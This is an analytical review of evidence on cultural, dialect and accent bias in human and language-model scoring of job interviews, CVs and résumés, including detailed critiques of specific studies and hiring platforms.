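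Levashina and colleagues combined studies of structured interviews. The racial gap was 0.20 in studies from before 1996 and practically zero in later ones, possibly because interviewers in the earlier studies more often rated candidates at the end of the interview instead of after each question, which leaves more room for a general impression to affect the ratings. The later result depends heavily on three field studies, which supplied 99% of the participants.

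*Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion, 2010) shows how close to equal the scores can get. The study covered interviews with 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency. The agency trained its 207 interviewers for two days and randomly assigned them to applicants in pairs. Each applicant had three 20-minute interviews, scored on anchored seven-point scales.

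| Interview | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and qualifications | 5.14 | 5.39 | 5.25 | 5.24 |
| Hypothetical situations | 4.93 | 5.05 | 4.87 | 4.90 |
| Past behaviour | 5.15 | 5.31 | 5.14 | 5.18 |

McCarthy and colleagues concluded that neither an applicant's race nor having an interviewer of the same race affected the ratings. In the interview about past behaviour, Black applicants' raw ratings averaged 5.49 with Black interviewers and 5.24 with White ones. But the researchers found no effect of sharing the interviewer's race when they used a statistical model that allows for each interviewer having rated many applicants.

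Structuring interviews therefore seems to reduce racial gaps within the United States. This is weaker evidence about interviews across countries, because people in the same country probably share many expectations about how to behave in an interview.

Structure also reduces, but does not remove, the reward for self-presentation. Levashina and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between verbal attempts to impress and interview ratings fell from 0.27 in interviews with little structure to 0.17 in highly structured ones. For non-verbal behaviour such as smiling, it fell from 0.40 to 0.30. They also found that applicants promote themselves more when asked about past behaviour than about hypothetical situations. Questions about past behaviour, which show smaller racial gaps, could therefore be harder on applicants who have learned not to boast.

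### Whose ratings should be the reference?

If panels in two countries disagree about a candidate, researchers have to decide which panel's ratings, if either, to treat as the reference.

The argument for using interviewers from the place where the job is located is that many jobs consist largely of talking to colleagues and customers, and someone whom local people misread may do such a job less well, however able they are. Local interviewers are a small sample of the people the candidate would have to deal with. Spence and colleagues found a stronger accent bias for high-communication jobs, which fits this argument. But the argument cannot justify the whole accent penalty, because it doesn't explain why Turkish-speaking students preferred an American accent in a maths tutor, or why the bias does not depend on how easily raters understand the candidate. Local interviewers are better placed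 to judge whether customers could understand the candidate than whether the candidate can plan a project.

Others prefer raters who share the candidate's background, because style is not ability. Suppose a candidate's self-praise is *s* = *a* + *c*, where *a* is ability and *c* is how much people in the candidate's culture usually overstate or understate it. A rater who assumes the norm of their own culture, *c*₀, will estimate the candidate's ability as

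*s* − *c*₀ = *a* + (*c* − *c*₀).

The error *c* − *c*₀ is the same for every candidate from that culture. A rater who knows the candidate's norm can subtract *c* instead of *c*₀ and get *a*. Bourdage and colleagues advise employers to include an interviewer who shares the applicant's cultural background where possible, because that person may better understand how the applicant presents themselves.

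Sharing a background does not guarantee this, though. The Turkish-speaking students marked down an accent from their own community, and Bencharit and colleagues note that Asian American raters in Paulhus's research, like European American ones, saw applicants who used active ingratiation as more hireable. Knowing how modest people talk may still help a rater interpret modesty, even if it doesn't reduce accent bias, but the studies above don't test this directly. It is also hard to decide who shares a background with, for example, a candidate who grew up in Hong Kong and studied in London.

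A third position is to judge both panels against later job performance instead of treating either as the reference. An interview rating is a prediction, so when two panels disagree, only how the person does in the job can show which panel was more accurate. This avoids having to decide whose taste is correct. But the employer must wait for the data, and if the measure of performance is a supervisor's rating, the supervisor may reward the same style as the local interviewers.

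These positions lead to different decisions when a language model agrees more with one panel than the other. Suppose a model's scores for Indian candidates correlate at 0.6 with a British panel's ratings and at 0.3 with an Indian panel's. Researchers would first need to check whether the Indian panel's ratings are less reliable. If the panels are equally reliable, an employer who trusts interviewers at the workplace might use the model for jobs in Britain but not for jobs in India. An employer who trusts raters with the candidates' background would not use it for Indian candidates in either country. An employer who cares about job outcomes would test whether the model's scores predict performance better than either panel's ratings do, because neither correlation proves that the model picks good employees. All three employers need to know where the human raters came from and how well the model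 agreed with each group.

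## Language model scores for interviews from different cultures

Interviewers in different countries can disagree about the same candidate, so a language model's scores may match one country's interviewers better than another's. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), the main study of how models score candidates from different cultures, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score interviews with job seekers from India and the UK. Both models gave the Indian candidates lower scores. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show whether those scores were unfair, but its figures rule out some explanations.

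### The gap between Indian and UK transcripts

The two groups of 100 candidates differed in age, student status and English background as well as country. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university, and they reported professional fluency in English. The UK candidates came from Prolific, lived in the UK or Ireland, and spoke English as their first language. Half of them were 30 or older, and 64 were students. Technical problems spoiled a few recordings, which left 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

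On the scale from 1 to 5, the median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones. Rao and colleagues tested the difference with the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the scores. The test compares every Indian transcript with every UK transcript, for a total of 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs. *U* is the number of pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, with ties counting as half. If the two groups scored alike, *U* would usually fall within 770 of 4,700, which is about half the pairs. For GPT-4o's hireability scores, *U* was 2,284.5, or 24% of the pairs.

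| Quality | Indian transcript higher, GPT-4o | Indian transcript higher, Gemini Flash 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% |

Gemini showed a significant gap on every quality except self-promotion. GPT-4o's gap on self-promotion was smaller than its others but still significant (*p* < 0.01). All the remaining differences had *p*-values below 0.001.

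If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the hireability gap is about 1 standard deviation for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Gemini. An employer who used GPT-4o's scores to pick the top-scoring half of this pool would select about 69% of the UK candidates and 31% of the Indian ones. GPT-4o's gap is about twice the 0.47 standard deviation penalty that Spence and colleagues found when people rated candidates with non-standard accents. However, the accent experiments mostly compared answers with the same content, while the answers here differed, so the comparison does not show that models are harsher than people.

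### Controlling for the wording

The researchers then checked whether measurable features of the language could account for the gap. For each quality they fitted the equation

score = *a* + *b* × UK + *c*₁ × lexical diversity + *c*₂ × sentence length + *c*₃ × reading ease + *c*₄ × hedging + *c*₅ × assertiveness + error,

where UK is 1 for a UK transcript and 0 for an Indian one. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is higher for short sentences and short words. Hedging and assertiveness measure how often words like "maybe" and "clearly" occur. The coefficient *b* is the expected difference between a UK and an Indian transcript that are the same on all five features.

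| Quality | UK advantage in points (*b*) | 95% confidence interval | Variation explained by the whole equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.61 | 23% |
| Positive impression | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 | 22% |
| Storytelling | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.04 | 29% |
| Self-promotion | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.49 | 17% |

UK transcripts therefore still scored higher after these controls. The paper does not report the gap in average scores without the controls, so it is unclear how much of that gap the five features explain.

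Rao and colleagues suggest that the models may reward sophisticated vocabulary and penalise long sentences, which could hurt speakers used to formal Indian academic English. The equation does not support the part about long sentences. For hireability, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014 if reading ease stays the same. But an extra word also lowers the Flesch score by 1.015 points, and each point lost raises hireability by 0.016. The net effect is

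−0.014 + 1.015 × 0.016 ≈ +0.002,

which is practically zero, and the other three qualities give similar results. Word length does matter. An extra 0.1 syllables per word goes with about 0.14 more points for hireability.

The equation also leaves out answer length. Lexical diversity usually falls as people talk longer, because they repeat words. Transcripts with high lexical diversity got lower scores for storytelling and self-promotion, which may simply mean that short answers scored lower. If the UK candidates gave longer answers, part of *b* reflects the difference in length.

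Controls of this kind can also hide bias. If a model gives undeserved credit for long words and one group uses more of them, holding word length constant removes that group's unfair advantage from *b*. The coefficient could therefore be larger or smaller than the actual cultural bias.

### Changing the names

The anonymised transcripts contained no candidate names, so the researchers ran a separate experiment on whether names affect the scores. They made eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts, changing only the candidate's name. Each version had a name for a different combination of gender (male or female), region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower), drawn from a list of 60. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. The analysis accounted for which versions came from the same transcript, so differences in quality between candidates could not distort the result.

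Region and caste had no significant effect on any of the four qualities. Gender had a small effect on hireability (*p* = 0.031) and positive impression (*p* = 0.034), but not on self-promotion or storytelling. The paper does not report which gender scored higher.

Rao and colleagues doubt that the gender effect is robust because the difference in hireability was not significant in a follow-up test (*p* = 0.275), but this is a weak reason to dismiss it. With two genders there is only one difference to test, so the *p*-value should hardly have changed unless the follow-up ignored which versions belonged together or split them into smaller groups. A better reason for doubt is that there were 12 tests, one for each combination of three name features and four qualities. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more would still have *p*-values below 0.05 about 12% of the time.

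The result differs from research on CVs that Rao and colleagues cite, in which LLM-based screening disadvantaged names associated with Black people and women. It also does little to explain the gap between India and the UK. All the names were Indian, so the experiment did not test whether a British name would raise an Indian candidate's score. Word choice could also still reveal where a candidate is from.

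### Is the gap cultural bias?

The scores are biased if the models gave Indian candidates less credit for equally good answers. Rao and colleagues find the gap concerning partly because both groups were randomly selected job seekers. But the candidates came from one university and one website for paid studies, so there is no reason to expect the groups to have performed equally well.

The gap is far too large to be chance, and names cannot have caused it because the researchers had removed them. It is unlikely to be specific to one company's models, since OpenAI's and Google's both showed it. Candidates in both groups got questions at random from the same pool, so differences in difficulty should largely average out. Women made up 64% of the UK group and 42% of the Indian group, but that explains little of the gap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored women at most 0.40 standard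 deviations higher than men on personality traits, and a difference of that size would produce a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations here.

Modesty is also unlikely to be the main cause. If the Indian candidates had scored lower because they were less willing to praise themselves, the gap should have been largest on self-promotion, but it was smallest there.

Age and work experience are stronger alternative explanations for the gap. A 35-year-old usually has more to say about leading a team than a 20-year-old student, and a human interviewer might also prefer the older candidate's answer. If experience explains the gap, the gap should disappear between students of the same age. The paper does not report that comparison, but the pair counts limit how much student status alone can explain. Students made up 64% of the UK group. If they scored exactly like the Indian students, and every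 other UK candidate outscored every Indian one, the Indian transcript would still score higher in about 32% of all pairs. The actual figures for hireability were 24% and 20%, so the UK students must also have outscored the Indian students. But the UK students may have had more experience, since at least 14 of the 64 were 30 or older.

First language could matter just as much. If fluency explains the gap, second-language speakers from Germany, for example, should also score lower than the UK group, and Indians who grew up speaking English should score higher than other Indians. The study included neither group. The fluency explanation also overlaps with cultural bias. Whether a lower score for less fluent English is unfair depends on how much English the job needs, and the prompt described only a generic professional role.

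Transcription errors may have contributed to the gap. Whisper can be less accurate with non-Western accents, and garbled sentences make a story harder to follow. If these errors caused much of the gap, it should shrink when people correct the transcripts, and it should be largest where clarity matters most. The UK advantage was largest on storytelling, which the prompt defined as a clear and concise story, but more experienced candidates might also tell better stories. The manual check found mostly errors in names, so transcription is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

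If cultural bias contributes to the gap, some of it should remain between candidates of the same age and experience when their transcripts are corrected, and raters familiar with Indian English should see a smaller gap than the models did. The data don't test either prediction. Some mixture of experience, fluency and bias seems most likely, but the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Native and non-native texts with the same content

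*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) comes closer to separating style from substance. It used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or a later deadline, or declined a request. Each email was paired with a native speaker's rewrite that had the same content. In the study, 1,536 Japanese people each read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on a set of statements. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the emails on the same statements. Neither the people nor the models received any information about the writers.

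People rated the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (how intelligent, competent and educated the writer seemed) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (how approachable, trustworthy and considerate). All six models also rated them lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95 for fluency, 0.62 for status and about 0.22 for solidarity.

Non-native wording alone can lower a model's rating of someone's competence by more than half a point, about as much as the UK advantage on hireability and positive impression. Human raters also give lower competence ratings to people with non-native wording. If this carries over to interviews in English, a human panel might also have scored the Indian candidates lower, and the model would agree with that panel partly because both made the same mistake.

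Orita and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce human attitudes in a weaker form, mainly because the models' gaps were usually smaller. But the models' scores also fell within a narrower range, where a gap of 0.4 points can move a candidate further down the ranking than a gap of 0.5 points does in a wider one.

The models' ratings also differed by the learners' first language, but the human ratings did not differ significantly. Models may pick up finer differences in the text. Part of the contrast may be statistical, though, because each email had only four or five human raters and their scores were much noisier than a model's.

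Rao and colleagues suggest that recruiters could spot cultural mismatches if the model explained its scores. The email study gives some reason to doubt this, because the models mentioned the writer's competence in at most 11% of their comments, even though their competence ratings clearly differed between the groups. A recruiter reading those comments would see remarks about grammar and could miss that the model had also rated the writer as less competent.

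### Agreement with people in different languages

Most studies of agreement across languages have people and models judge text written by AI. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half about local culture and the rest about health and finance. Thirty language models answered them, though not every model in every language. Three native speakers and GPT-4 then judged the answers, either by choosing the better of two or by scoring one at a time. The table shows agreement as Fleiss's kappa.

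| Task | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Better of two answers, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When scoring single answers, GPT-4 agreed with people least in Bengali and Odia. People agreed with each other about equally well in all ten languages, so noisy human ratings do not explain GPT-4's lower agreement in these two. Watts and colleagues also compared how people and GPT-4 ranked the models by average score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.43 in Bengali and 0.53 in Odia, but 0.91 in Telugu. These figures are imprecise because each ranking contained only about 15 models.

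An LLM that rates interviews usually scores one transcript at a time, the task GPT-4 did worse on. Having the model compare candidates might therefore work better across cultures, although nobody seems to have tested this with interviews.

GPT-4 also gave higher scores than people did and missed grammatical mistakes in the Indian languages, whereas Indian candidates got low scores for their English. A model may be too lenient in a language it handles poorly and too strict with an unfamiliar variety of one it handles well, so an employer cannot assume that its scores will always be too high or always too low.

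Later studies confirm that agreement varies, but in no simple pattern. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), people and LLMs rated chatbots' answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The LLMs used a much narrower range of scores and were less sensitive to nuances of language and small factual differences. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the two disagreed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in most of the others. Their scores were closest on how coherent and natural the text was.

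*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also reports better agreement on language than on other qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human rater reached a weighted kappa of 0.83 on language quality but about 0.1 on two other criteria. The human rater gave nearly every answer a zero on those two, which itself lowers kappa, but Gemini's average score was also about ten times the human's.

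The amount of text available in a language does not reliably predict how often an LLM agrees with people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes from several countries. The institutes compared an LLM's labels with people's on whether chatbot answers were acceptable and safe. The labels differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili, which has far less text online than Japanese or Mandarin. Each language had different human raters, and often only a few, so some of the variation may come from the raters.

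Agreement between models and people can vary between cultures even when the language is the same, as it is for Indian and British candidates interviewed in English. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated AI-written stories about their own community on a scale from 0 to 100. Five LLMs, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest were in English. The models' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo stories and 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa stories, but no model's correlation was statistically significant for the AmaXhosa stories after correction for multiple tests. The models scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the community did.

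With about 40 stories and four raters per community, some of these differences could be due to chance or disagreement among the raters. The task also depends much more on cultural knowledge than most interview questions do. Still, a model that agreed well with Luo raters would have been a poor substitute for AmaXhosa raters, and averaging over all five communities would have hidden this.

A few studies found nearly equal agreement across languages. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human raters sorted parts of medical conversations into categories. Their agreement was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, although the check covered only ten conversations per language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.63 between GPT-4o and people who labelled chatbot answers in South Asian languages as safe or unsafe. Both tasks have defined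 categories, so they depend less on personal judgment than rating hireability does. However, the joint government test found that defined categories don't guarantee equal agreement.

Another way to test a model is to give it the same content in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models and 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3. Kappa understates the models' consistency here because all the answers were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, which pushes kappa down. For example, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 on one dataset where it accepted 98% of the answers, but these figures imply that it gave the same verdict in about 96% of comparisons between two languages. Verdicts were less consistent on maths questions, where GPT-4o's figures imply the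 same verdict in only about 80% of comparisons.

Some researchers don't check whether language models agree with human ratings in the languages where agreement is most doubtful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLMs as judges. Eight had no comparison with human ratings or known answers, and three of those eight used LLMs to judge text in languages with little training data. One paper describes a judge for five languages but compares it with people only in English.

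### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare human and LLM ratings of hireability for candidates from two or more cultures under the same conditions, which is the main gap in the evidence. Rao and colleagues covered two cultures but had no human ratings. Maity and colleagues had ratings from three HR managers, but all their speakers were from Asia, and they warn against applying the results to other regions. Sylvara and colleagues had people and Llama 3.1 rate interviews from Switzerland and the United States, but for personality, not hireability, and the Swiss interviews were live while the American ones were typed.

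The closest study covering several languages comes from psychiatry. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), an LLM used interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia to estimate their scores on a standard symptom scale. For interviews in languages other than English, mostly Spanish and Korean, its estimates correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.53. It underestimated the total score by 4.8 points in Spanish and 6.9 in Korean, though the difference between the two languages could be due to chance. It also underestimated scores for the English interviews. These results are mildly encouraging because the model made similar errors in each language, even though its prompt was in English. But clinicians rate symptoms such as anxiety against written definitions, whereas recruiters rating hireability rely much more on their own idea of a good candidate,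 which is likely to differ between cultures.

Indian and British recruiters could rate the transcripts that Rao and colleagues already have. If both groups' ratings showed a gap as large as the one in the models' scores, differences in experience or fluency would become the more likely explanation, although the recruiters might share the models' bias. If neither group's ratings showed much of a gap, that would be strong evidence that the models are biased.

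## Experiments that change the answer, the prompt or the model

The Indian and UK candidates in the study by Rao and colleagues differed in age, experience and first language, any of which could explain the gap between their scores. An experiment can rule out most of these explanations. The researcher takes one answer, changes a single feature, such as the grammar, and has the model score both versions. The candidate's experience and ideas are the same in both, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from how the model responds to the changed feature.

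### What a controlled change can show

Suppose a model's score for version *v* of answer *i* is

*m*ᵢᵥ = *q*ᵢ + *s*ᵥ + *e*ᵢᵥ,

where *q* is the credit for the substance of the answer, *s* is the effect of the wording and *e* varies at random from run to run. When the researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's, *q* disappears. Averaging the differences over many answers makes the random part small, and the effect of the wording remains. The same reasoning applies when the researcher keeps the answers fixed and changes the prompt or the model.

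These experiments are cheap because they need no human ratings. However, a model that gave every candidate a 3 would pass any test of whether irrelevant changes affect the score. Researchers therefore also make changes that should matter, such as deleting a required qualification, and check whether the score falls. A model that passes both tests can still disagree with interviewers about real candidates, who differ in many ways at once. When an experiment reveals a fault in a model, it doesn't show whether people have the same fault.

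### Hedged and confident answers

Hedging means softening a statement with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether hedging lowers candidates' scores. They collected 100 questions for software engineering interviews and prepared a confident and a hedged answer to each, using GPT-4o to add the hedges. Seven models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on an anchored scale. Most of the models were small, and the largest were Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each simulated interview contained ten randomly chosen questions, and each model scored 20 interviews in each style.

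Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. A 3 on this scale means that the answer meets requirements, so only the confident answers met them on average. The gap of 0.67 points is 20% of the confident score. The paper's headline figure is 25.6% because it divides the gap by the hedged score.

All seven models rated the confident answers higher, by about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the paper gives a gap of 1.03 in one place and 0.53 in another. Only 0.53 fits the overall average, so 1.03 is probably a misprint.

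Some of the gap may come from content, because some of the published pairs differ in more than hedging. When asked about managing several projects, the confident candidate uses "task management tools", which the hedged candidate never mentions. A hedge can also indicate how much a candidate knows. Someone who believes they "saw something about" a company's expansion seems to know less about it than someone who learned of it through research, so an interviewer could reasonably score the two differently.

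The experiment also doesn't show how much any group of real candidates loses by hedging. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a finding that women use 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in interviews and men use 20.3. In a 150-word answer, the difference is about a quarter of a hedge, far less than the difference between the two versions in the experiment. Candidates from cultures that value modesty might hedge much more, but the study did not test this. Rao and colleagues controlled for hedging words and still found a UK advantage, so hedging is unlikely to explain all of it.

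The models' comments would not help a recruiter notice the problem. The most common criticism was a lack of detail, which appeared in the comments on 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. A recruiter would probably conclude that the candidate had said too little, not that the phrasing had lowered the rating.

### Grammar and dialect

Kharchenko and colleagues also removed articles such as "the" and "an", which speakers of Korean and many Slavic languages often drop in English. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals (*p* < 0.001). The paper reports only *p*-values for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is still evidence that grammar typical of some second-language speakers can affect an interview score when the content stays the same.

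The evidence on dialect is stronger and covers newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 15 short self-introductions in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. The 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about each speaker. On average, they called the speaker hireable 30 percentage points less often when the introduction was in African American Vernacular English. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and it was statistically significant in 14.

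For "professional tone", the gap was 77 percentage points. Part of that may be because people often use "professional" to mean standard English. The gap in hireability is harder to defend, because the speakers had said the same things about themselves. The introductions resemble answers to "Tell me about yourself", although they didn't come from real interviews. Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than most people's speech in an interview.

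Names had the opposite effect in a separate experiment with short biographies, where all 19 models called people with Arab or Black names hireable slightly more often than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against discrimination by name, which is easy for outsiders to check, and have paid less attention to dialect. The study did not test this explanation, but its results show that a model can pass a test for name bias and still fail one for dialect bias. The finding that caste and region in Indian names had no significant effect on interview scores is therefore weak evidence that the same model treats Indian English fairly.

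Having models compare candidates might improve their agreement with people, as *PARIKSHA* suggested, but it could also make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English with standard English versions that meant the same. Three models rated the texts from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in African American Vernacular English got worse ratings even when the models read them alone, and the gap grew when the models rated both versions together.

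Two texts that mean the same thing differ in little except dialect. Real candidates also differ in what they say, which might reduce the effect. The increase was less consistent across other versions of Llama. Even so, an employer who switches from scores to comparisons should repeat the dialect test.

### Errors in the transcript

Speech recognisers have trouble with some accents, including in video interviews, according to earlier work cited in *Lost in Transcription* (2026). In the paper's own experiment, viewers rated a speaker and the content of a talk lower when the subtitles contained recognition errors, even though the speaker's appearance, accent and delivery stayed the same.

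These viewers could hear the speaker, and the errors still affected their ratings. The effect could be larger for a model that receives only the transcript, because it cannot check the text against a recording. But language models are often good at guessing the intended word. No experiment appears to have measured how these errors affect an LLM's interview scores, although researchers would only need to have a model score the raw and corrected versions of the same transcripts.

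Models that process the recording directly need no transcript but may react to the accent itself. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested how helpful speech models' replies were to people with different accents. The gap in average helpfulness between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. In a test that ranked groups of replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The task was unrelated to hiring, so the study shows only that speech models can treat accents differently and that the size of the effect depends on the model.

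### Background details that survive anonymisation

Besides word choice, an anonymised text can contain other clues to a candidate's background. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied such clues in résumés rather than interviews. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, one version might mention Tamil and temple volunteering, and another Mandarin and building computers.

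Models could easily infer candidates' ethnicity and gender. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. Candidates' languages revealed their ethnicity, and removing them lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies and activities mainly revealed gender.

Eighteen models then scored each résumé from 1 to 100 or compared it with the neutral version. Tan and colleagues found that the models tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but a model could still treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers in Singapore, where about three quarters of people are Chinese. Some of the preference may therefore reflect the perceived usefulness of Mandarin rather than ethnicity itself, though a candidate could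 lose a place either way.

Interview candidates mention the same kinds of detail, particularly when asked about themselves. Replacing names and places doesn't remove details such as volunteering at a temple. It is unknown whether the effect is as large in a transcript, where the detail is a small part of a much longer text.

### Nine models and the same ten answers

The experiments described so far changed the candidate's text. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* kept the text fixed, changed the model and repeated the scoring. In March 2026, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated ten answers to interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The prompt named Google, Meta or Amazon as the employer and either a mid-level or a senior engineering job. The models rated each combination 10 to 50 times, for a total of 4,600 ratings.

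"Leaning Hire" made up 77% of the ratings and "Strong Hire" 0.4%, and no model gave "No Hire". The paper concludes that the scale had collapsed to about two usable categories. But all ten answers were examples of good answers from a popular online guide to interview preparation. If they were about equally good, a rater should give them about the same score. The absence of "No Hire" ratings suggests a collapsed scale only if some of the answers deserved that rating.

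The narrow range also affects the reliability figures. The ICC for repeated ratings ran from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on the model. A low ICC can mean that the model is erratic or only that all the answers got similar scores.

| Model | Share of answers with the same rating every time, worst to best run | Standard deviation between answers | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 80% | 0.44 | 0.85 |
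| GPT-5.4 | 80–100% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60–80% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10–50% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Gemini 3 Flash repeated its ratings much less often than GPT-5.4-mini but had more than twice the ICC, because its scores differed more between answers. In GPT-5.4-mini's worst run, its repeated ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.15. If it rated a more varied set of candidates and its scores spread out as much as Gemini 3 Flash's did here, the same random variation would give an ICC of about 0.96. With the same spread, Claude Haiku 4.5's ICC would be about 0.72, so it seems that more varied candidates would not fully make up for its inconsistency.

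Three models had an ICC above 0.75, the paper's threshold for good reliability, although its text mentions only one. The models' scores varied even though the researchers had set randomness to zero or the lowest available value, so employers can't assume that this setting makes scores repeatable. The figure for GPT-4's repeatability in the study with professional recruiters came from a much more varied set of answers, so it is not directly comparable.

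Agreement between the nine models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52. The similar quality of the answers and differences in how strictly the models rate also lower this figure. The models agreed more on how to rank the answers, with each model's average rank correlation with the others between 0.49 and 0.79.

The paper also warns that two models from the same company can disagree more than models from different companies. This warning rests on one pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, whose rankings of the ten answers correlated at only 0.31 for the senior job at Google. The other same-company pairs it lists correlated at 0.89 and 0.94. With ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so more data is needed to support the warning.

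The paper also wrongly reports that identical answers received ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question. In fact, each question had its own answer. Most models gave "Leaning No Hire" to the answer to "Tell me about yourself", while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always gave "Hire" to the answer about not knowing something. The self-introduction may have been a weaker answer, or models may rate self-introductions more strictly in general. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have needed several answers of different quality to each question.

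Comparing models on a single answer avoids this problem. On the questions about conflict and tough feedback, GPT-5.4-pro always gave "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4-mini always gave "Leaning Hire", even though the answer, question and prompt were the same. An employer who upgraded from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4-pro in the middle of a hiring round and kept the same pass mark would treat later candidates more strictly.

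### The same CV and the same script on commercial platforms

Commercial products add their own prompts and software around the model, so testing the model alone may not show how they behave. For *Humanless Resources?*, researchers at Privacy International, a UK-based campaign group, submitted identical applications to two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. They created ten identical job listings for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. For a technologist job, its scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. The scores also varied when the researchers sent ten copies of the same CV to a single listing.

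An employer on Talenteria could set a score below which the software rejects candidates automatically. A threshold of 6 would have rejected two of the ten identical legal officers. When the researchers tried a threshold on new listings, the software applied it inconsistently. It rejected two technologists with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score.

Talenteria also conducts video interviews with an automated interviewer. The researchers gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the system asked different follow-up questions in each session and sometimes repeated a question. The test candidates always answered the follow-up questions by saying they would have to get back to it. The range therefore measures how much the whole interview varied, which is what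 matters to a candidate, but it overstates how much the scoring model would vary on a fixed transcript.

CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the job advertisement scored higher than the researchers' own CVs on both platforms, even though ChatGPT left placeholders where the degree should have been. Privacy International suggests the software was matching keywords. That seems likely, but the CVs differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

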